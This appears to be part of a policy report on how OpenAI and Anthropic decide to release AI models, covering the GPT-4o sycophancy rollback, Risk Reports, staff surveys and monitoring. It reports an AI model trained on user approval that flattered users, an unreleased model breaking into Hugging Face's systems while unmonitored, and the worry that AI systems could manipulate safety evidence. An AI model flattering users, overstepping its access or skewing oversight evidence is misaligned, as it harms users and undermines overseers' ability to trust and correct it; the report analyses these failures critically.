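OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. Its Preparedness Framework covers severe risks such as bioweapons, so it didn't help with this update either.

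None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rival company Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

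The A/B result was less reassuring than it looked. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model and were also among the usual measures in OpenAI's A/B tests. A model trained to win approval will tend to win it, whether by being more useful or by flattering people. The ratings don't show which, and a larger test would only have measured approval more precisely.

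OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of what it calls "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users in the test had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call.

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test record. If the employees are right, OpenAI's leaders had more than a vague concern to consider, and the launch is harder to defend.

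### A complete bundle with a gap in it

The evidence bundle was complete under OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI had run the required tests, the results were good, and no rule allowed a tester's doubts to stop a launch. Enforcing the same rules more strictly would therefore have led to the same decision. OpenAI had required the wrong set of evidence and given testers' doubts too little weight.

OpenAI doesn't name the person who approved the launch in either of its accounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't identify who made the final decision. A manifest like the water company's, with the extra field for unresolved objections, would have recorded the approver's name and the testers' warning.

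OpenAI quickly revoked the update, but the version it restored had gone through a process that lacked the same test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A company that discovers a missing test should also run it on the version it plans to restore.

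Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Because the cases aren't confined to the few days of the April update, they suggest that withdrawing that version left much of the problem in place, though they don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises.

OpenAI also published no end date for its approval of GPT-4o, and the model became hard to withdraw. OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that OpenAI later set its retirement for 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. An expiry date set at launch would at least have given users notice and forced OpenAI to decide whether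 to renew the approval.

### Adding the missing test

OpenAI promised to include sycophancy in its pre-release tests, and it published results within a few months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. OpenAI based these figures on a random sample of the model's answers, so this time the A/B test measured sycophancy itself as well as users' reactions to it.

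However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scorer graded the final tests, the model may partly have learned to get high scores from it, much as GPT-4o had learned to please users. It would be useful to have people check a sample of answers without seeing the scores. The card also gives no pass mark, so it's unclear what score would have blocked the launch.

OpenAI soon used the new test again. When it announced a "warmer and friendlier" GPT-5, it said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The announcement also fulfilled another promise from May, to tell users about even subtle changes.

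A new test covers only the fault that prompted it. In October 2025, OpenAI ran new tests on the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 50.7% of that version's answers met the company's policy on emotional reliance, and 27.3% met the policy for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. For an update released on 3 October, the figures were 97.6% and 92.6%.

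The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly, and almost any other version would have scored somewhat better. But the August version had launched without these tests, three months after OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance wasn't part of the release process. OpenAI has since added both subjects to its standard safety tests.

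Sycophancy has become harder for outsiders to track. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) contains no score for it, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, has no section on it. OpenAI may still test for it privately. Both cards cover emotional reliance, which overlaps with sycophancy but differs from it, since a model can praise a terrible business plan without making the user emotionally dependent.

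### Releasing in stages

OpenAI first tried the April update on a small group of users in an A/B test, then released it to everyone in about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a week-long release to 5% of them would still have exposed 25 million people to the flattery, but it would have spared the rest. Users noticed the problem within a weekend, so a week would probably have been long enough to catch it, provided that staff read the complaints as well as counting the ratings.

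OpenAI said it planned to add an "alpha" phase before some launches, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it directly. Their comments should reveal more than a thumbs-up, because they can describe what bothers them. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, so they may not react as other users would. The GPT-5.5 Instant card describes online experiments but doesn't mention an alpha phase.

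Staging works less well for rare harms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a trial with 10,000 people would include about seven such users. If an update doubled that number, a standard statistical test at the 5% level would miss the change about a third of the time. For serious harms, a small release would also need the separate safeguard that R-BED requires.

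### Letting an objection stop a launch

In its second account, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as possible reasons to block it. The commitment on qualitative signals would have made the biggest difference in April, because the testers had already raised doubts.

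But a veto based on impressions can be arbitrary. People disagree about tone. For example, some users who lost GPT-4o complained that GPT-5 was cold. The Star (2025) reports that even the specialists who rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations sometimes disagreed. Adding testers makes the problem worse. If ten testers each have an independent 10% chance of feeling that something is wrong with a good update, at least one of them will object to about 65% of good updates.

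Hindsight also makes the testers' objection in April look stronger than it did then. It is well known because it proved right, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they doubted most updates, overruling them in April was a more reasonable mistake.

The best answer is to let an objection pause the launch and start a short investigation with fixed rules, instead of ending the matter. For GPT-4o, it might have gone like this:

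1. The tester writes down what felt wrong and attaches the conversations.
2. Staff give the old and new versions the same 50 prompts, including bad business ideas and rash personal plans.
3. Reviewers who don't know which version is which pick the more flattering answer in each pair.
4. If they pick the new version at least 32 times, the launch stays blocked until the team has fixed the problem or someone has signed an exception.
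5. If they pick it fewer than 32 times, the launch can go ahead with the objection on record.

If the two versions were equally flattering, the new one would reach 32 only about 3% of the time, so an unfounded objection would rarely block a good update. If it were more flattering in 80% of such pairs, it would almost always reach 32. The test might take a day or two, but it would show only that the new version flatters people more, so somebody would still have to decide beforehand how much flattery is acceptable.

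Testers who can't say what is wrong could start by trying to tell the two versions apart without labels. If they fail, the objection probably isn't worth delaying a launch for. If they succeed, the conversations they used may help them describe the problem.

### Later conflicts between tests

OpenAI's results conflicted again in August 2026, when the warning came from an offline test. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the messages from GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policy, three times the 3.3% for the model it was replacing in ChatGPT. OpenAI called the difference statistically significant but released the model, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm.

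This decision had better support than the one in April 2025, because the online experiments assessed the model's responses as well as whether users liked them. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, and the version of GPT-5.5 Instant released in May had done worse, at 83.9%. But OpenAI said it would investigate the disparities between its offline and online results after launch. Because the subject is self-harm, it should have done this before launch. OpenAI had made the same promise in the GPT-5.5 Instant card three months earlier.

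The GPT-5.5 Instant card doesn't mention objections from testers or name the person who approved the release, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to let qualitative signals block a launch. The company is still under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, and that a memo linked to his announcement set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Someone responsible for that goal shouldn't also make the final decision on a tester's objection.

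Regulators may learn more than the public knows. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

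## Anthropic's evaluation intervals and staff judgement

In April 2025, OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than its testers' doubts. By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since relied partly on the opinions of its own staff. Its newer models score so highly on some automated safety tests that the tests can no longer show that a model is safely below a danger threshold. Anthropic has also changed how long a safety finding stands before it must be reviewed.

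The rules are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that the company first published in September 2023.

### From three months to six

The 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training efficiency. If a company doubles both its computing power and its training efficiency, effective compute rises fourfold. The policy set the three-month limit because a model can also improve after its main training, for example through fine-tuning or better tools.

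The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, which meant the tests were supposed to give a warning while a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that had just passed could grow only fourfold in effective compute before its next test, so in theory it couldn't reach the dangerous level unnoticed. This is a better basis for an expiry date than a round number of months, because it depends on how fast the system can change. But Anthropic found that it couldn't predict the buffer with any confidence using its methods, and in October 2024 it settled for informal estimates.

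The 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit from three months to six. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

That is a fair reason, since two careful rounds a year may reveal more than four rushed ones. But a finding can then be twice as old before anyone checks it. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by keeping a short check every three months and doing the full assessment every six.

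### A round of tests three days late

Anthropic published the revision with the results of its first review of its own compliance. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late. It explained on its policy page that the delay had let its teams improve their "elicitation", which means getting a model to perform at its best in a test. To resolve the issue, Anthropic clarified how to measure the interval between evaluations and extended it to six months.

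A three-day delay hardly matters in itself, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. Missing the deadline seems to have had no effect on any AI model, whereas the gate in the simple model would have returned "expired" for those three days. Anthropic mentions no suspension, and the policy now in force doesn't require one when an assessment is late.

More seriously, the same review found that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model can pass a weak test when a stronger one would have caught it, even if the test is run on time. Anthropic thought the risk of badly underestimating its models' capabilities was low, and it began to track such gaps.

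Anthropic concluded, among other things, that its policy needed more flexibility. Its response was better than OPM's extension of expired approvals, because Anthropic finished the late tests and changed the interval for future ones. Still, a company that can change its own deadlines after missing them is under little pressure to meet the next one.

### Risk Reports under version 3

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Four smaller updates followed. As of November 2026, the latest was version 3.4, in force since 8 July. The main collection of evidence is now the Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's public models together, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

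| Policy | Regular interval | What triggers an earlier assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Three months | A fourfold increase in effective compute |
| 2024 | Six months of improvements after training | A fourfold increase in effective compute |
| 2026 (version 3.4) | A Risk Report every three to six months | A public model that is significantly more capable, or an internal one that could pose significantly greater risks, than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public |

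Anthropic has 30 days to publish the extra analysis after it decides that an internal model meets the description. Both triggers now depend on judgement. Two people could calculate a fourfold increase in compute and compare their results, whereas Anthropic decides what "significantly more capable" means.

The August 2026 Risk Report covers an unreleased model called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Under the public trigger, a new public model weaker than Model 2 might therefore not need its own analysis, even if it is stronger than any model the public has used before.

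Each report describes the risks as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The August report was published on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest allowed. If the next report comes six months later, the public will by then be relying on a finding about seven months old. Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that staff would not have to rush their analysis of very recent changes. It had the same reason for the longer interval in 2024.

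The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, both approve a Risk Report. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, normally receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

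Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But they can receive the report up to a week after the board does, so their review isn't a condition of approval. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. The compulsory rule also creates a conflict of interest, because executives who decide that a model is below the threshold spare the company a compulsory review.

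A change in safeguards doesn't automatically end a finding either. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the latest Risk Report, or to track and report any departures, which it can do only if it notices them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on a large set of exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted 11 months, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, says the company hadn't noticed it earlier. In August, Anthropic revised its February verdict on this risk for the worse.

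The February finding was therefore partly wrong on the day the executives approved it, and no expiry date could have fixed that. Safeguards are part of the configured system, so the evidence should have included a check that the filters were on everywhere the model was used. The regular reports did at least give Anthropic an occasion to correct itself in public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because they disclose alarming information that Anthropic could have withheld.

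### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Under Version 3.0, this commitment is no longer independent of what Anthropic's competitors do.

Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

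Two narrower commitments to delay remain:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

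Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. Under the first commitment, a delay could also end because a competitor had caught up, even without new evidence about the safety of Anthropic's model. The company can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so, but the people running it at the time would decide.

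The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly decisions the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests very strictly. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but they don't show what finding would make it stop next time, which was the main value of a commitment made in advance.

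GovAI, a research organisation, takes a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the added transparency, although the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it won't keep. That is reasonable, but a Risk Report is no longer a gate in the strict sense, because executives can conclude that the risk is high, explain why they are going ahead, and still comply with the policy.

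### Surveys of 18 and 16 employees

Anthropic's findings about AI research show the weakness of relying on judgement most clearly. Until version 3.0, the policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to make a case that the model's own goals didn't pose an unacceptable risk.

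Anthropic used benchmarks to rule out that a model could do a researcher's whole job. A model that fails at research tasks lasting a few hours clearly can't do that job. A high score doesn't show that a model can, because the job involves months of work with other people.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached that point in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, it had barely reached the scores Anthropic had set in advance for a straightforward rule-out. The company therefore also surveyed 18 employees who were among the model's heaviest users in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of them believed that Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role. Anthropic expected the model to struggle to match a junior researcher at staying coherent over several weeks, investigating problems and working with colleagues.

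In February 2026, the evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 was less reassuring. The model exceeded most of the thresholds on short tasks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the rule-out rested primarily on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It reports that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate such a role with current or near-future "scaffolding" (the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools), but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance.

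Both decisions went through the same internal process. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model under its existing safeguards but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He also complained that outside testers had only days to examine the model.

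Anthropic did take one sensible precaution when it released Opus 4.5. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, to the standard that AI R&D-4 would require. Mistakenly ruling out AI R&D-4 would then matter less, because the company would do much of the extra work anyway. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after the model's launch, so outsiders couldn't examine it beforehand.

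### What the 16 answers showed

Anthropic still relied heavily on the survey in its first Risk Report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined that finding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and a summary of how staff had followed up on the answers.

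The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is far from a very low risk.

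Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because one of the five never directly answered the question as intended, METR suggested reporting that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR's summary of its original review (2026) describes the earlier wording as miscounting a missing response as a negative one.

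Checking whether people have understood a question is good practice, but Anthropic checked only the answers that implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 employees may also have misunderstood the question, and correcting them could have moved the result towards a higher risk. METR saw no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had access only to summaries.

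The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title referred to "ASL 4", the stricter set of safeguards under consideration, and its introduction described employees' answers as a main input to the decision. The key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Based on its own trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work.

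METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. The additional evidence supports the conclusion about risk, but it does not justify the release decision because it did not exist when Anthropic made that decision.

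Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, which limited METR's independence. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions. METR wants to remove the general veto from future reviews, and it should, because when a company has a veto, readers can't tell how many critical reviews it has blocked.

### Why ask staff at all

Staff who have worked with a model for weeks can judge things that short tests miss, such as whether it loses track of a project, repeats a mistake after a correction or misleads a colleague about a result. No benchmark in Anthropic's suite covered a junior researcher's job over several months, so excluding staff opinion would have weakened the evidence.

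The small number of people surveyed is less of a problem than it looks. If the 16 had been a random sample and all of them had said no, the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes would be about 17%. With 60 people it would be about 5%. But this bound only concerns how many employees hold an opinion, and is little help in judging whether the opinion is correct. If everyone at the company shares a blind spot, even a survey of the entire staff will reflect it.

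Respondents also have a stake in the result, which could lead them to understate the risk. Crossing a threshold could delay a product they have worked on and affect the value of any shares they own. The share value matters more now that Anthropic has filed to list on the stock market. Staff could also overstate the risk, since people who build a model may be too impressed by it, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

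### Surveys for a different threshold

Anthropic continued to survey employees after Opus 4.6. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 18 employees took part in the next survey. Mythos Preview outperformed the best humans on every automated research task in the suite, so Anthropic could no longer use the suite to distinguish one strong model from another. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

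The threshold had changed in the meantime. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to accelerate it further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, for example, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

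The July update added that the overall pace of progress must actually rise. If progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI, and AI kept it steady, AI would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It argues that progress might then simply continue as before, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. It admits that this has proved difficult to define.

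This makes staff opinion less useful. Employees can compare a model with a junior colleague because they have worked with both, but they have never seen how fast their field would be moving without AI. Anthropic still had to judge how much AI had sped up its research for the August Risk Report. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were reaching the limit of what they could measure. It still rated the risk as low.

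Comparing such ratings over time can mislead, since a model can stay below the threshold partly because the threshold has moved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the changes to the policy since February. A policy hash, like the one in the water company's manifest, would let software detect that the policy had changed.

The August report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned. Claude may well find errors that people missed, but its approval should count for very little. Anthropic warns in its own policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, they may be able to manipulate the evidence.

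### A stronger survey

METR recommends surveying more people, using neutral wording, and having respondents either choose from options such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or give their own percentage. It also recommends that Anthropic report how long respondents had used the model and what access they had. These changes would take little effort, and asking for a percentage would have shown whether the 16 employees meant 1% or 40%.

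Anthropic should also decide before the survey how it will follow up, and ask everyone the same follow-up questions, whatever they first answered. It could publish the first answers next to the final ones. An outside organisation could collect the responses anonymously and also survey researchers who have used the model but don't work for Anthropic.

Anthropic could also test the predictions by asking staff to forecast smaller events whose outcomes will be clear within weeks, such as whether the model will complete a particular research project without help by a given date. After a few rounds, Anthropic would know whose 10% forecasts come true about one time in ten, and could give more weight to those people's views on the threshold.

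A direct trial of the job would be better still. Anthropic could give the same ten projects, each lasting several weeks, to the model and to new researchers, and have senior staff grade the work without knowing who did it. If the model failed all ten, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would still be about 26%, so the trial wouldn't settle the matter alone. But it would measure what the model can do, rather than what people believe it can do. A trial this long could delay a release, and if the model improved in the meantime, it would need another trial.

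Even a well-designed survey's findings should expire sooner than they do under Anthropic's policy. The question put to staff in February covered only the next three months, so that period was roughly over when METR published its review in May. The next Risk Report came out in August. A finding based on a three-month forecast should expire after three months and be renewed only after a new survey.

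## Three OpenAI release decisions in 2026

Anthropic assesses all its public models together in its Risk Reports, whereas OpenAI decides on each major release separately. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers and then to the public, released GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber functions, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical"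 threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development too.

A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compare the scores with levels, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts.
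3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts the residual risk and makes the decision.
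6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The two reports are the evidence bundle, and the chief executive has much the same role as a federal authorising official. The advisory group can't block a release. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. This is defensible because the person who accepts a risk should be free to reject advice. But there should be a public record when the group is overruled, and these rules don't require one. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but not what the group recommended.

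OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

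Neither report has an expiry date, and an approval ends mainly when something changes. A new frontier model needs a new assessment. An existing model needs one if OpenAI changes how it deploys the model so significantly that the old reports no longer reasonably apply, for example by letting customers fine-tune it. Smaller updates need one only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, so someone has to notice the increase before a new assessment can begin.

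OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice, comes closer to an expiry rule. When OpenAI accepts a model's risk under this framework, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". For a model with restricted cyber functions, one such condition might be that someone finds a reliable way round the restriction. The framework also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

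Writing these conditions down before launch is a good idea because staff don't yet have a popular product to defend. But OpenAI doesn't promise to publish them, and meeting one doesn't automatically stop the model. If the basis for accepting the risk has been seriously weakened, OpenAI reassesses the risk and updates its report as appropriate. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. The model can keep running during any of these reviews.

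OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it thinks the framework no longer suits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The new version doesn't seem to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still uses the same three categories with their High and Critical thresholds.

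### GPT-5.6 and the federal review

OpenAI's published case for GPT-5.6 mostly concerned misuse. According to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, the company said that Sol, the strongest version, was below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its safeguards included trained refusals, real-time filters and account monitoring. OpenAI had also run an automated search for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 chips running for a year. That figure only measures effort, and the number of jailbreaks that still worked at launch would be more useful to whoever had to accept the risk.

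In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed and limited the model to about 20 vetted partners, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that approval would be "customer by customer", according to Washenko (2026) in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

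The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. In early July, Commerce approved a broad launch, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model*, a Reuters story based on an Axios report. The restricted phase had lasted about two weeks.

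The review took place under an executive order that President Trump issued in June. The order set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. As described, the framework gives Commerce time to examine a model before the partners receive it, but no power to forbid a public launch. Commerce's approval in July therefore seems to have rested on OpenAI's cooperation rather than on a legal requirement to obtain a licence.

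OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models under export controls, citing risks to national security. It lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Claude Fable 5 was already available when the order came, so the government revoked an existing permission and then granted a new one.

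The government made a request before the public launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could in theory have refused. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose access to its best products may not feel free to refuse. Washenko's article on the arrangement carried the line "So much for voluntary review," which is a little too strong because a request, unlike an order, leaves room for negotiation. Still, how voluntary a review is depends on the consequences of refusing it.

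Other developers can learn little from either federal decision. Business Standard mentions no test result that would explain why Commerce suspended Anthropic's models or why it restored them. Its account of the GPT-5.6 approval contains no test results, pass mark, end date or name of the responsible official, most of which a federal agency would have to provide before putting its own payroll system into service.

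Government testing is still valuable because CAISI doesn't profit from a launch. But the tests have the narrow purpose of finding threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse, so they would not have settled the later conflict between GPT-5.6's offline and online results on self-harm.

A later federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, is also voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

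### The July breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity as the two developments that showed the growing risks.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The mistake shows a weakness in any scheme that assigns safeguards according to capability. If staff underestimate a model, they will give it weaker safeguards, which may fail to reveal the mistake.

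OpenAI now runs a monitor that samples signals inside the model at every token (a word or part of one). The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

That rule still depends on an estimate of capability, but comparing a new model with an existing one is easier than predicting everything the new model can do. It would be safer to monitor every model by default and require a signed reason to switch monitoring off. A 20% surcharge makes this expensive for large models, but it would cost much less for small ones.

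### GPT-6 Astra: released at the Critical threshold

OpenAI paused work on Astra in August because of the early cyber results. From 7 August, it monitored all use of the model with tools. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. This means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

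The release began two days later. The authorisation was conditional, and the public version had restricted cyber functions. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can argue that a dangerous model is safe to release because users can't use the dangerous capability, because monitoring would stop them before they did too much harm, or because only trusted people have access.

CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes how OpenAI used the third argument in November. It released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers who do authorised security work. OpenAI said the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

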